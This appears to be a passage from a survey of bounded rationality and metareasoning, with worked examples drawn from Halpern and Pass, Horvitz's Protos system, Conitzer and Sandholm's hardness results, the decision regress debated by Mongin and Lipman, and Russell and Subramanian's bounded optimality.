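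She could ignore the lamp and go Left. That earns the full 10 in a Bright world and 2 out of a possible 5 in a Dark one, so she is sure of at least 40% of the best available expected payoff. Liu proves that no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger share after every signal from every such circuit, unless satisfiability problems can also be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. This result concerns the worst case, and many real signals are easy to interpret. If the agent only wants to do well on average, and the number of possible signals is modest, she can simulate the circuit many times and estimate the conditional probabilities from the frequencies. Even so, a model that doesn't count the computation needed to find those probabilities may leave out the hardest part of her problem.

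### The value of computational information

Once machines are the things the agent chooses, Halpern and Pass can put a price on information that only helps with computing. Let q be a message she might receive. The value of computational information is:

[average over q of (sup over M of EU(M given q))] − [sup over M of EU(M)]

"Sup" means the least upper bound, used instead of a maximum because an infinite set of machines may have no best member. Otherwise, this is the ordinary value of information, with machines in place of acts.

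In the example of the safe with the $1,000,000 secret, suppose the agent has time for 2^20 tries at the 40-digit combination. With no help, her chance of opening the safe is 2^20/2^40, or about one in a million, and her expected payoff is about $0.95. If she learns the first 20 digits, she can try every remaining combination and is certain to get the $1,000,000. Those 20 digits are therefore worth $999,999.05 to her, although their value in the standard calculation was zero.

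The same formula gives the worth of fewer digits:

| Digits known | Chance of opening the safe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,048,576 | $0.95 |
| 1 | 1 in 524,288 | $1.91 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | $977 |
| 19 | 1 in 2 | $500,000 |
| 20 | certain | $1,000,000 |

Each of the first twenty digits doubles the expected payoff, so the first adds 95 cents and the twentieth adds half a million dollars. A twenty-first would add nothing, since she can already open the safe in time and the tries are free.

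If each try costs a ten-thousandth of a cent, the first row changes. Without any digits, a try brings in less than that on average, so an agent with time for only 2^20 tries should leave the safe alone. If tries are free, she should use all of them. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, address the same problem in games that use cryptography. If players can run only fast algorithms but running them is free, they should use any spare steps to guess a secret key, because a tiny chance of success is better than none. Psomas and colleagues change the definition of equilibrium so that negligible chances don't count. They don't treat a player's reasoning as part of the strategy, because they say this makes definitions cumbersome. A small charge for computing would also stop the guessing, as long as it exceeded the expected prize.

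In the primality bet, the agent might pay to learn which machine always answers correctly in time. If she thinks n is equally likely to be prime or not, and her own quick tests rarely show which it is, her best option without this information is worth little more than 1. A machine that always answers correctly in time is worth 10, so the information is worth almost 9. If someone drew n at random from all the numbers below 2^40, always saying "not prime" would be worth more than 9, and the same information would be worth less than 1.

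Halpern and Pass extend the idea to conversations. Suppose an agent wins 100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100. A blind guess is worth 1 on average. With seven yes-or-no questions she can find the number by halving the range each time, so the conversation is worth 99. If the informant will instead tell her the number only after she factors the product of two large primes, the answer is just as informative, but the conversation is worth about nothing if the cost of factoring exceeds the prize.

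Halpern and Pass also connect this with zero-knowledge proofs, a tool from cryptography. Such a proof convinces a listener that a statement is true, but she learns nothing else from it that she couldn't have computed herself with a little more work. They prove that if an agent already knows that the statement is true and how every machine behaves, talking to the prover is never worth more to her than a suitable upgrade to her computer.

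A similar puzzle arises in classical information theory, where a deterministic computation can't add information to its input. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) measures information relative to an observer with limited computing time, and finds that this rule no longer holds. For example, a cryptographic random number generator uses fixed rules to stretch a short seed into a long string. For an observer who can't reverse those rules in the time available, the string contains far more information than the seed.

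### Why an agent might ignore good evidence

Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to the first evidence they hear and sometimes ignore later evidence. Halpern and Pass show that an agent whose payoff includes a penalty for reading evidence may do the same without making any mistake.

Suppose a hidden digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Before guessing the digit, an agent can read independent signals, each of which is right 70% of the time. She gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 0.03 for each signal she reads. If she decides in advance how many signals to read and then goes with the majority, her prospects are as follows.

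| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.694 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.687 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.664 |

She should read three signals and ignore the rest, because the fourth and fifth together would raise her accuracy by about 0.053 but cost 0.06. An even number is never worth reading here, because the last signal can at most produce a tie. The order of the evidence now matters. If the signals are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, she guesses 1, but if the same signals arrive in reverse order, she guesses 0.

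Three is the best number of signals if the number is fixed in advance, but a machine can also decide after each signal whether to read another. With these figures, the best rule is to keep reading until one answer has two more signals in its favor than the other. This takes about 3.4 signals on average and gives an accuracy of 0.845, for an expected payoff of 0.741.

A stopping rule like this also produces belief polarisation, in which people hear the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose Ann has already seen one signal for 0 and Ben has seen one for 1. Both are then offered the series 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. After the first signal, Ann has seen two more signals for 0 than for 1, so she stops and answers 0. Ben has seen one of each, so he reads two more signals, both for 1, and answers 1. Neither reasoned badly, but Ann stopped before seeing the four signals for 1.

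Halpern and Pass's model also explains status quo bias. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that when Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those already enrolled in a plan chose a new one much less often than newly hired colleagues did. In the model, someone with a plan already knows what it is like and only has to spend effort studying the alternatives. If her plan is good enough, studying them isn't worth the effort. A new colleague has no plan to fall back on, so the same study is worth more to him. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found that a longer list of alternatives sometimes made people even more likely to stick with what they had. Halpern and Pass can reproduce this by assuming that getting started takes more effort when the list is longer.

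These examples show only that the behaviour could be rational. Nobody measured the 0.03, and the start-up cost was included because it gives the right answer. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that the framework alone puts hardly any limits on behaviour, and that the predictions come from particular assumptions about cost. Liu makes a related point, that models of this kind generally assume a limit on thinking and derive how people would behave under it. Halpern and colleagues expect that experiments could test a proposed cost function. A good test of the signal model would be to make the evidence easier to read and check whether people rely less on their first impressions.

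### Changing machines partway

The original model covers one decision, and the agent picks her machine once. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass let her reconsider while the machine is running. They find that she may not want to continue with the machine that was best at the start.

In their example, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A simple machine yields 2 on input 0 and 4 on input 1, for an average of 3. An elaborate machine yields 3 and 4, but using it subtracts 0.75 from the payoff whatever the input, so its average is 2.75. The agent should therefore start with the simple machine. Now suppose that the simple machine reads a 0. The agent gets 2 if she keeps it and 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 if she switches to the elaborate one. She would like to switch, even though she was right to start with the simple machine.

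The conflict arises because the cost depends on the whole machine, including the parts that a given input never uses. When the agent plans, she counts the 0.75 she would waste if the input were 1, but she ignores it once she knows that the input is 0. Halpern and Pass prove that the two points of view agree whenever the cost of a run depends only on what happens during that run, as it does with running time. An agent whose only computing cost is time can therefore plan at the start, including when to stop, and have no reason to abandon the plan later.

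Making such a plan can still be hard. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) examines how much an agent who makes several moves in a row could gain from better information. Even if she never forgets anything, calculating the value of perfect information is NP-complete, and so as hard as satisfiability. Working out whether a piece of information is worth its price may cost her more than the information itself.

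## When should an agent stop thinking and act?

An agent who can't work out a full plan for her own thinking can still ask whether the next computation is worth the time and memory it would take. If it is, she carries it out and asks again. If no computation is worth it, she acts. This is metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop. She has to estimate a computation's worth before she knows its result.

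### What a computation is worth

Suppose act A is worth 10, and act B is worth either 4 or 14. The agent thinks the two values equally likely, and a calculation would show her which is right. B is worth 9 on average, so without the calculation she takes A and gets 10. With it, she takes B half the time, when it is worth 14, and A the other half, for an average of 12. She should therefore do the calculation if the time and memory it uses reduce her payoff by less than 2.

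In general, let c be a computation and r a result that it might give. The value of computation is:

VOC(c) = [average over r of (max over acts a of EU(a given r))] − [max over acts a of EU(a)] − cost(c)

Horvitz had a version of this formula in 1987. He divided the value of reasoning into the value of the best act it makes available and the losses from the reasoning itself. He counted delay among those losses, along with the disadvantage to a physician who can't follow a program's reasons for its advice. In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated computations as acts that an agent chooses by their expected value.

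The value of a computation is never negative before subtracting the time and memory it uses. Tuisov (2027) proves this in *Search as Computation Allocation* with the argument behind Good's theorem on free evidence. The value can be zero: if an agent would choose option A whether option B is worth 4 or 9, she gains nothing by finding out which, and even a quick calculation would be a waste.

The amount she learns from a computation is a poor guide to its value. Suppose one of two acts is worth 10 and the other 10.02, and she has no idea which is which. Finding out which is better settles an even-odds question, as finding out B's value did, but it raises her expected payoff by only 0.01 instead of 2. Tuisov shows that an agent who always picks the most informative computation may get an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one.

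### When the first step gains nothing

The formula assumes that the agent acts as soon as she has the result of c. This assumption makes the formula easy to apply, but it can give badly wrong results when computations are useful only in combination.

Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is now worth 5 plus two unknown terms. Each term is +3 or −3 with equal chance, independently of the other, and the agent can work out either one, which reduces her payoff by 0.1. B beats A only if both terms are +3, which makes it worth 11. Learning one term moves B's expected value from 5 to 8 or to 2. She takes A either way, so the formula gives the first computation a value of −0.1, and an agent who relies on the formula acts at once. Her other options compare with acting at once as follows.

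| Plan | Average payoff before costs | Average cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A at once | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Learn one term, then act | 10 | 0.10 | 9.90 |
| Learn both terms, then act | 10.25 | 0.20 | 10.05 |
| Learn one term, and the other only if the first is +3 | 10.25 | 0.15 | 10.10 |

The last plan is the best. It finds the 11 whenever it is there, which happens a quarter of the time and gains 1 over taking A. It always learns the first term, and it learns the second term half the time. If learning each term reduces the payoff by k, the plan gains 1/4 − 3k/2 over taking A on average, so it is better whenever k is below 1/6. Always learning both terms would be better than taking A only if k were below 1/8.

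To find such plans in general, the agent has to work backwards. She decides what she would do after each possible series of results, then values the first computation assuming she will continue in the best way. Tuisov calls this the dynamic value of computation, in contrast to the one-step, or myopic, value. The dynamic value is never lower than the myopic value, because she can always stop after the next result. So an agent who looks only one step ahead may stop too early but never thinks for too long. However, Tuisov notes that finding the best allocation of computation is generally as hard as the search problem the agent was trying to solve.

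### Answers that improve with time

An agent can stop thinking at any moment only if she always has an answer she can use. Trial division doesn't give her one when the number is prime, because it doesn't prove the number is prime until the last division. In 1988, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced anytime algorithms, which always have an answer ready and tend to improve it the longer they run. For example, a route planner can start with any route that visits every stop, then swap pairs of stops whenever this makes the route shorter.

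An algorithm's performance profile is the quality of its answer as a function of time. Suppose that after t minutes a planner has found a route that saves 100 × (1 − 1/2^t) dollars, and that each minute of delay costs $5. The first minute saves $50, the second $25, the third $12.50, the fourth $6.25 and the fifth about $3.13. The planner should stop after four minutes, for a net gain of $73.75.

Horvitz had asked for similar properties in 1987. He wanted the value of a partial answer to rise smoothly with the time spent and eventually reach the value of the complete answer. He also pointed out that methods which produce useful partial answers typically take longer to finish than methods which don't. An agent that is certain to have enough time to finish is better off with a method that doesn't produce them.

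In practice nobody knows the exact profile for a new problem. A controller can forecast it from statistics on earlier runs, then adjust the forecast based on features of the problem or how well the current run is going.

When information arrives bit by bit, the agent also has to decide when to start. In a made-up example from *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026), a program reads four blocks of text, one per second from time 0, and has to answer a question about them by 4.5 seconds. If the question comes only at the end of the text, at 4 seconds, a search made for that question finishes at 5.25 seconds, which is too late. The program could instead index everything as it reads, which guarantees an answer on time but uses 3.25 seconds of processing. Or it could guess the question, and if its guess is right 60% of the time, it answers on time 60% of the time. Indexing looks clearly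 better when there is enough processing time for it, but a program limited to 2.75 seconds of processing can't build the full index, and guessing may be its best chance of answering on time.

### Protos

Horvitz built a system called Protos to test these ideas on medical decisions. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes how Protos chose between treatments while a patient's condition was getting worse. Protos drew its medical knowledge from belief networks, which are graphs of the probabilities linking diseases to symptoms. Calculating an exact probability from such a network can take far too long, so Protos calculated upper and lower bounds and gradually narrowed the gap between them.

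Before each stretch of reasoning, Protos estimated the value of one more. It treated every probability between the bounds as equally likely, and weighed the expected benefit of narrower bounds against the harm from delay. Once the estimate was zero or negative, it stopped and recommended the best act for the midpoint of the bounds. It could also stop if the same act was best for every probability between the bounds.

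A simple case with invented numbers shows how this works. A patient has either a severe illness, which calls for a dangerous treatment, or a mild one that needs no treatment. The utilities are:

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 80 | 70 |
| Don't treat | 20 | 100 |

Treating is better if the probability of the severe illness is above 1/3. Suppose the bounds on that probability are 0.1 and 0.5. The midpoint is 0.3, so a program that had to act now would not treat. But the exact probability might be above 1/3, and averaging over that possibility makes an immediate exact answer worth about 3.1.

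But computing the exact answer takes time. Suppose that meanwhile the value of treating a severe case falls from 80 to 65. Treatment is then worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.4. The probability is less likely to exceed this higher threshold, and treatment would help less if it did, so the exact answer is now worth only about 0.9. If the delay also reduces the payoff by 1 whatever the program does, the program should stop and act on the midpoint.

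To measure the harm of delay, Horvitz and Rutledge asked a decision maker to imagine an instant cure that might kill him painlessly. They asked what risk of death would make this cure as attractive as ordinary treatment at a given time. If he would accept a higher risk when ordinary treatment comes later, the increase measures the harm of waiting. They expressed it in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death.

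In one of Horvitz and Rutledge's cases, Protos had to decide whether to recommend dangerous ventilation therapy for a patient who might have a life-threatening respiratory problem. It stopped its analysis after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy. Horvitz and Rutledge then ran the analysis to the end and found that the full result, had it been available instantly, would have led to the same recommendation.

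This illustration is little evidence of how often Protos would have been right. Horvitz and Rutledge point out that other algorithms could solve these networks faster than theirs could finish. They chose a slower method because its progress was easy to predict, and expected the approach to be most useful for larger networks. Protos also looked only one stretch ahead, so it could have stopped too early in a case like the one with two unknown terms.

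### Three hard problems

*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proves that three basic tasks in metareasoning, where a program plans its own thinking, are hard in the worst case. Most metareasoning systems face these tasks in some form.

The first task is to divide time among several problems. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and has until 5 a.m. to plan delivery routes in three cities. It has a default plan for each city and an anytime algorithm that can improve each plan. The most it can save in five hours is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours it could save 4, but only by spending all six on the third city. The company therefore can't build the best six-hour schedule by adding an hour to the best five-hour one.

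This problem is NP-complete, even if the company knows exactly how much each algorithm will save after any amount of time. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this by showing that a solution would also solve the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. In their proof, each item becomes an algorithm that saves nothing until it has run for a time equal to the item's weight. Its savings then rise steadily until they equal the item's value.

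The proof depends on the long start with no progress. If returns diminish from the beginning, as they did for the route planner, a fast method that Boddy and Dean published in 1994 works. Conitzer and Sandholm reply that real algorithms often have a set-up phase, and that some make faster progress again when they switch to a different kind of improvement. Their proof also doesn't rule out a method that is fast when the numbers involved are small.

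In the second task, the agent has to decide which of several possible acts to evaluate. For example, a robot can dig for gold at one site, silver at another or copper at a third, or it can stay put.

| | Chance of finding it | Utility if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

Digging and finding nothing is worth 0, and staying put is worth 1. The tests for silver and copper are always right, but the test for gold is sometimes wrong. Without any tests, the robot should dig for silver, which is worth 1.5 on average. With five units of time, it should test for silver first. If there is silver, it should test for gold next, since copper is worth less than silver. If not, it should test for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28, compared with 2.25 for starting with copper and about 2.23 for starting with gold.

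The differences are small here, but finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, even if the agent can take at most one step to evaluate each act and every act turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. Even deciding whether a given act should come first is hard.

The third task is to find out what situation one is in. A robot comes to a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. Any other combination destroys the robot, so it has to be certain before it tries anything. It can run these tests:

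- Check whether it is inside a building. "Yes" means that the gap is a staircase, while "no" rules nothing out.
- Drop something and listen for it to land. A sound rules out the canyon, and silence rules out the staircase.
- Try to walk around the gap. Success rules out the canyon, and failure rules out nothing.

If more than one answer is possible, each is equally likely. A robot with time for only one test should check whether it is in a building, because neither of the other two tests can make it certain of anything by itself. If it has time for two, it should drop something first. If it hears a sound, it should then check for a building; otherwise, it should try to walk around. This plan is worth 5/12 on average, against 1/3 for starting with either of the other tests. As with the two unknown terms, the best computation to start with is worthless by itself.

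Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this task is NP-hard even if every test has only one possible answer in each situation. If answers can vary, it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe this is harder still.

These results apply when the agent has a fixed amount of time. Conitzer and Sandholm left for later work the case where each step of thinking lowers the payoff. They also say they are not arguing against metareasoning. A worst-case result doesn't rule out a method that is usually fast, or one that is always fast and nearly optimal. But an agent can't in general expect to find the best way to spend her time in less time than she hoped to save.

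### Deciding how to decide

If choosing how long to think takes thought, the agent should presumably also choose how long to spend on that choice, and so on without end. People do stop somewhere, and Lin (2014) describes the problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a regress of this kind in 1949 to attack the idea that an intelligent act must follow from intelligent planning. People can plan well or badly, so by the same reasoning intelligent planning would need a plan of its own. Mongin (2000) replies in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* that an endless series is not enough to refute a theory. Game theorists often assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know this, and so on, and nobody considers that absurd. Mongin considers a regress of decisions harmless if the recommendations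 stop changing at some level, and vicious otherwise.

He then describes a case in which they never stop changing, using a simple version of the framework in Mongin and Walliser (1988), *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*. Suppose a firm should employ 100 people when the wage is low and 60 when it is high. The firm pays programmers to work out its hiring rule, and a rule with more distinct answers costs more to work out.

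At the first level, the firm ignores the cost of the programmers and adopts the rule "100 if the wage is low, 60 if it is high". At the second level, it counts that cost and should drop the rule, because "always 100" leads to the same hiring with less programming when the wage is low, and "always 60" does when the wage is high. But the firm now needs a method for picking between the two simple rules according to the wage, and that method also has two possible answers. At the third level, the firm counts the cost of the method and drops it for the same reason. Mongin proves that unless the best number to hire is the same for every wage, the firm will always reject at one level what it chose at the level before.

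He concludes that optimizing is irrational in some circumstances. A good principle of choice should give the same answer whether the agent applies it to the problem alone or to the problem together with her way of applying the principle. He calls this reflective coherence. Some object that people only ever reason through a few levels. He answers that the regress is a test of whether the choice to use the principle satisfies the principle itself, and that nobody has to work through the levels one by one.

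The model is more fragile than this conclusion suggests. Mongin acknowledges that it depends on the wage affecting the cost at every level, and that the regress could otherwise behave quite differently. In the example with 100 and 60, the firm also hires the same number of people at every level (provided that all one-answer rules cost the same), even though the regress never settles on a method. A manager who only wants to know how many people to hire could therefore stop at the first level and lose only some programming costs.

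Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He is addressing economists, who seem inconsistent if they explain people's mistakes by the difficulty of finding the best act but assume that the same people find the best decision procedure. In his example, someone can take $100 or an amount that depends on whether a 500-digit number is prime. A model of her must include her doubt about the number, as with the digit of √2, and ways of reducing it, such as using a computer. She may be unsure how well those would work, so the model must also include that doubt and ways of reducing it, such as buying a book of algorithms.

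Lipman asks whether this process of adding doubts and remedies ever reaches a point where there is nothing left to add. It generally doesn't after any finite number of rounds. It may not even after infinitely many, because a procedure that no single round contains then becomes possible. This procedure investigates a doubt from the first round, then one from the second, and so on through all of them. But mathematicians can continue a sequence beyond infinity using transfinite numbers, and Lipman proves that the process always ends if it goes on long enough.

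The proof needs a limit on how many aspects of her uncertainty the agent can learn about from one computation. Without a limit, there would be at least one possible computation for every set of states. A collection always has more subsets than members, so there would always be more computations than states she is uncertain about. But the limit can be infinite, so it isn't very restrictive.

At the end of the process, the model contains all the agent's options and all her doubts about them. Lipman assumes that she takes the option that seems best to her. Her impressions may be badly wrong, but he argues that only how she sees her options could explain her choice. So an economist can say without contradiction that someone with limited rationality uses the best procedure, as long as "best" means best in her own view.

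Lipman's theorem answers the economist's question but doesn't help the agent much. The economist, not the agent, works through the infinite sequence, and the theorem doesn't specify what she should compute. It assumes she already has some impression of each option, including thinking further. Mongin wants the method of choice to justify itself, while Lipman lets the agent start from an unjustified hunch, as anyone who has to act before a deadline will do in practice.

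The practical answer for a system's designer is to make the top level of deliberation quick. If every level took a tenth as long as the one below it, even an endless series of levels would add only a ninth to the time spent on the original problem. Protos had just one extra level, which made quick estimates, and its calculations included the time those estimates took. Horvitz also suggested limiting the share of an agent's resources used for reasoning about reasoning. Such a rule won't make the best use of the agent's time, but the hardness results suggest that looking for the best use may take more time than it saves.

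### Learning how long to think

Several systems from 2026 learn a rule of this kind by practice. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) had programs play computer games that don't pause while the player thinks. The main program is a planner, which explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. A much smaller neural network, called a gate, uses the state of the game to set how long the planner runs. The gate learns from the results of many games which states reward longer planning, and does not calculate the value of computation.

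In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate can have the planner run for one to four frames while a fast network that doesn't look ahead keeps playing. The planner explores 32 continuations per frame whatever the gate decides, so the gate can gain only by using the same total computing power at better moments. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board stays still but thinking uses up the player's clock. A player whose time runs out has to finish the game with the fast network.

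Muppidi and colleagues compared the gate with planners that always run for the same length of time, and averaged the results over 100 games.

| Game | Best fixed planning time | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (points) | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris (points) | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake (points) | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex (expected score against opponents) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go (expected score against opponents) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

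The best rule of thumb tested for Hex was to think as long as possible on every move, which scored 0.46. For Go, the other board game, it was to save time for the middle of the game, which scored 0.50. Varying the planning time doesn't help by itself, since choosing it at random did worse than the fixed times.

The gate's choices suit each game. In Tetris, the agent reacts at once when the board is nearly empty, since almost any placement will do, and plans for longer when the board is crowded. In Pac-Man, it plans longest when the ghosts are far away and reacts quickly when one is close, because a nearby ghost will catch a player who stops to think. A crowded Tetris board is also dangerous, but stopping to think doesn't add to the danger.

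Muppidi and colleagues mention the paradox of planning about planning and avoid it by design. Each decision by the gate takes a tiny fraction of the time the planner needs. Learning when to plan takes much more computation, but that happens in training, before the game begins, and isn't included in the scores. The planner also uses a perfect simulator of each game, which few agents outside games have.

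*Learning Robot Metareasoning* (Magnino, Marino and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to robots, where the world is less predictable. The robot carries out one short plan while it works out the next. A longer plan gives it more time to compute but leaves it unable to react until the plan ends. A small network chooses each plan's length using the robot's surroundings, its current plan and statistics on the planner's search progress.

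Magnino and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles. They ran 100 trials in each of three settings and got these success rates.

| Setting | Learned length | Always 0.1 s | Always 0.5 s | Always 0.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wall and three erratic obstacles | 97% | 12% | 73% | 63% |
| Merging past another robot | 100% | 100% | 63% | 61% |
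| Five obstacles crossing a highway | 99% | 78% | 92% | 8% |

No fixed plan length did well in all three settings. The shortest plans were perfect for merging but nearly useless at the wall, where the robot needs time to find a way round. When merging, the learned policy began with long plans to find a safe route and switched to the shortest ones as it passed the other robot. Without the statistics from the planner, the success rate across the three settings fell from 98% to 86%. In another simulation, a drone had to carry a load on a cable to two targets and hold steady at each. It succeeded in 80% of trials with the learned policy and in none with any fixed length.

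Both groups mainly compared their systems with ones that think for a fixed time. Their results are good evidence that an agent under time pressure should vary how long it thinks, but weaker evidence that it has to learn how long to think. Neither group tested its network against a program like Protos that estimates the value of further computation directly. A hand-written rule that shortens the robot's plans near obstacles might also have done well.

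Varying the plan length brought no benefit in one task, in which a simulated robot arm had to push a T-shaped block onto a target. The network chose the same length every time, which was also the best of the fixed lengths. Magnino and colleagues attribute this to the task. The planner's model of the arm and block was exact, nothing disturbed them, and the arm earned nothing extra for finishing early, so there was little to gain from stopping to look again.

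## Which program is best under a deadline or a charge for time?

The game-playing gates and robot controllers did their computationally intensive learning in advance, when delay did not reduce the payoff. Bounded optimality, the standard that Russell and Subramanian proposed in 1995, also assumes that a designer picks a program once, without time pressure, and that the agent then runs it on many problems. Horvitz had used the term in 1987, but Russell and Subramanian defined it exactly and found some cases in which a designer can work out the best program.

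### What a machine can do in time

An agent function specifies what an agent does at each moment, given everything it has perceived so far. At many moments the agent may do nothing, for example because it is still thinking. The designer loads a program, l, into a machine called the architecture, M. In each time step, M takes in the latest input, carries out a limited number of instructions, updates its memory and produces an action.

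Running l on M produces one agent function, Agent(l, M). Many agent functions have no program that produces them on a given machine. Those that do have one make up the feasible set:

Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run}

Feasibility is a stricter requirement than computability. For example, one agent function gives the right answer in the primality bet the instant the number appears. Trial division will eventually find each answer, so the function is computable. But a player with pencil and paper can't produce the answers that quickly, so the function isn't feasible for him.

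To compare programs, the designer needs a set of environments E, a probability p(E) for each, and a utility U for everything that happens in an environment over time. The value of a program is its average utility:

V(l, M) = sum over E of p(E) × U(what happens in E when M runs l)

A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest value V among those its machine M can run, whereas a perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions, feasible or not. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) expresses a program's value as its performance minus a penalty for the computation it uses. Russell and Subramanian don't need to subtract anything for time, because a slow program acts later and the utility U already depends on when the agent acts.

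They illustrate the difference with chess. Suppose the machine is an ordinary personal computer, and the environment is a series of games against grandmasters under tournament rules. A programmer might try to get perfect play by having the computer search every line to the end and return the best move. The program would find that move eventually, but Russell and Subramanian say that such a program may take 10^50 times too long. At the board it would just sit there until its clock ran out. So a program that computes the best move in every position can have an agent function that loses every game. (Today's chess programs beat every grandmaster, but they do it by finding good moves in time, without searching to the end.)

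Suppose the computer has 8 megabytes of memory for its program. That is 2^26 bits, so there are 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because this number is finite, at least one program must have the highest expected score at chess. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that he wanted a definition of intelligence that was sure to have a solution, and that a machine's finite speed and memory guarantee one.

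We can know that a best program exists without knowing which one it is. Russell and Subramanian do not identify the best program for chess, and turn to a much simpler machine.

### Three rules and a clock

The simpler machine has a stock of rules, each a small decision procedure that recommends an act. The designer knows each rule's running time in seconds and its quality, which is the average reward for following its recommendation without delay. A program is a fixed sequence of rules. The machine runs them in order on the same input, then takes the act recommended by the highest-quality rule that has finished.

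Each problem is a separate episode that ends when the agent acts. The next episode starts from a new random situation, so the program with the highest payoff per episode also has the highest total payoff.

Suppose there are three rules. The quick rule has a quality of 0.4 and takes 2 seconds, the medium rule has 0.6 and takes 5, and the slow rule has 0.7 and takes 9. An agent that acts before any rule has finished gets nothing.

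With a known deadline, Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is a single rule, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. Only the quick rule can meet a deadline of 3 seconds. The medium rule is best with a deadline of 6 or 8 seconds, and the slow rule is best with 10. With the 8-second deadline, the last 3 seconds are unused because the rules can't build on each other's results.

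If time costs a fixed amount c per second, the best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest value of

quality − c × running time

Russell and Subramanian's examples of such charges include consulting a lawyer and keeping a taxi waiting. For the three rules, the values are:

| Rule | Charge of 0.1 | Charge of 0.05 | Charge of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick (0.4, 2 s) | **0.20** | 0.30 | 0.36 |
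| Medium (0.6, 5 s) | 0.10 | **0.35** | 0.50 |
| Slow (0.7, 9 s) | −0.20 | 0.25 | **0.52** |

The medium rule is better than the quick one when the charge is below about 0.067 per second, because it takes 3 more seconds to add 0.2 of quality. The slow rule is best below 0.025 per second, because it takes 4 more seconds than the medium rule to add another 0.1.

Russell and Subramanian's theorem is correct for their machine, which runs the whole sequence of rules whatever they find. Under a charge for time, a slightly more flexible machine would have a much better program, because it could run the medium rule only when the quick one fails. Suppose that quality is the chance of getting the right answer, which is worth 1, that the quick rule can tell when it has failed, and that the medium rule still succeeds on 60% of the problems where the quick one fails. At a charge of 0.05, this program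 succeeds 76% of the time and incurs an average time charge of 0.25, so it is worth 0.51, compared with 0.35 for the best single rule.

### A deadline that could fall at any moment

The agent often doesn't know when its time will run out. Russell and Subramanian consider the case where a signal, called a herald, announces the deadline as it arrives, and the agent can still act if it responds at once. The agent should then have an action ready early and use any further time to look for a better one, so a sequence of rules can be better than any single rule.

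Let T_i be the time at which the i-th rule in a sequence finishes, and let P(t) be the probability that the deadline has come by time t. Let Q_i be the highest quality among the first i rules. The value of a sequence of m rules is:

V = sum over i from 1 to m of [P(T_(i+1)) − P(T_i)] × Q_i

The term in brackets is the probability that the deadline falls after rule i finishes and before the next rule does, in which case the agent gets Q_i. The last rule has no next rule, so 1 replaces P(T_(i+1)).

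Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds.

| Program | Value |
|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Medium only | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Slow only | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38 |
| Medium, then quick | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |

Running the quick rule and then the medium one is best. This program's performance profile is 0 for the first 2 seconds, 0.4 until 7 seconds, and 0.6 from then on. When the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the 10 seconds, a program's value is the average height of its profile over that time. Adding the slow rule after the other two would not help, because it would finish at 16 seconds. If the deadline were instead spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds, running all three rules in order would be best, with a value of 0.51.

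Running the quick rule first gives the agent an answer worth 0.4 during the 5 seconds in which the medium rule is running, which adds 0.20 to the average. It also makes the medium rule finish 2 seconds later, which takes away 0.12. The sequence therefore beats the medium rule on its own by 0.08. If two rules can both finish under an evenly spread deadline, running the quicker one first raises the average when it has more quality per second. Here the quick rule has 0.2 per second and the medium rule 0.12.

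Russell and Subramanian's own example has rules of (0.2, 2), (0.5, 5) and (0.7, 7), again with a deadline spread over 0 to 10 seconds. They calculate that running all three in order is worth 0.25. Running the 5-second rule alone is worth the same, because it has the same quality per second as the 2-second rule.

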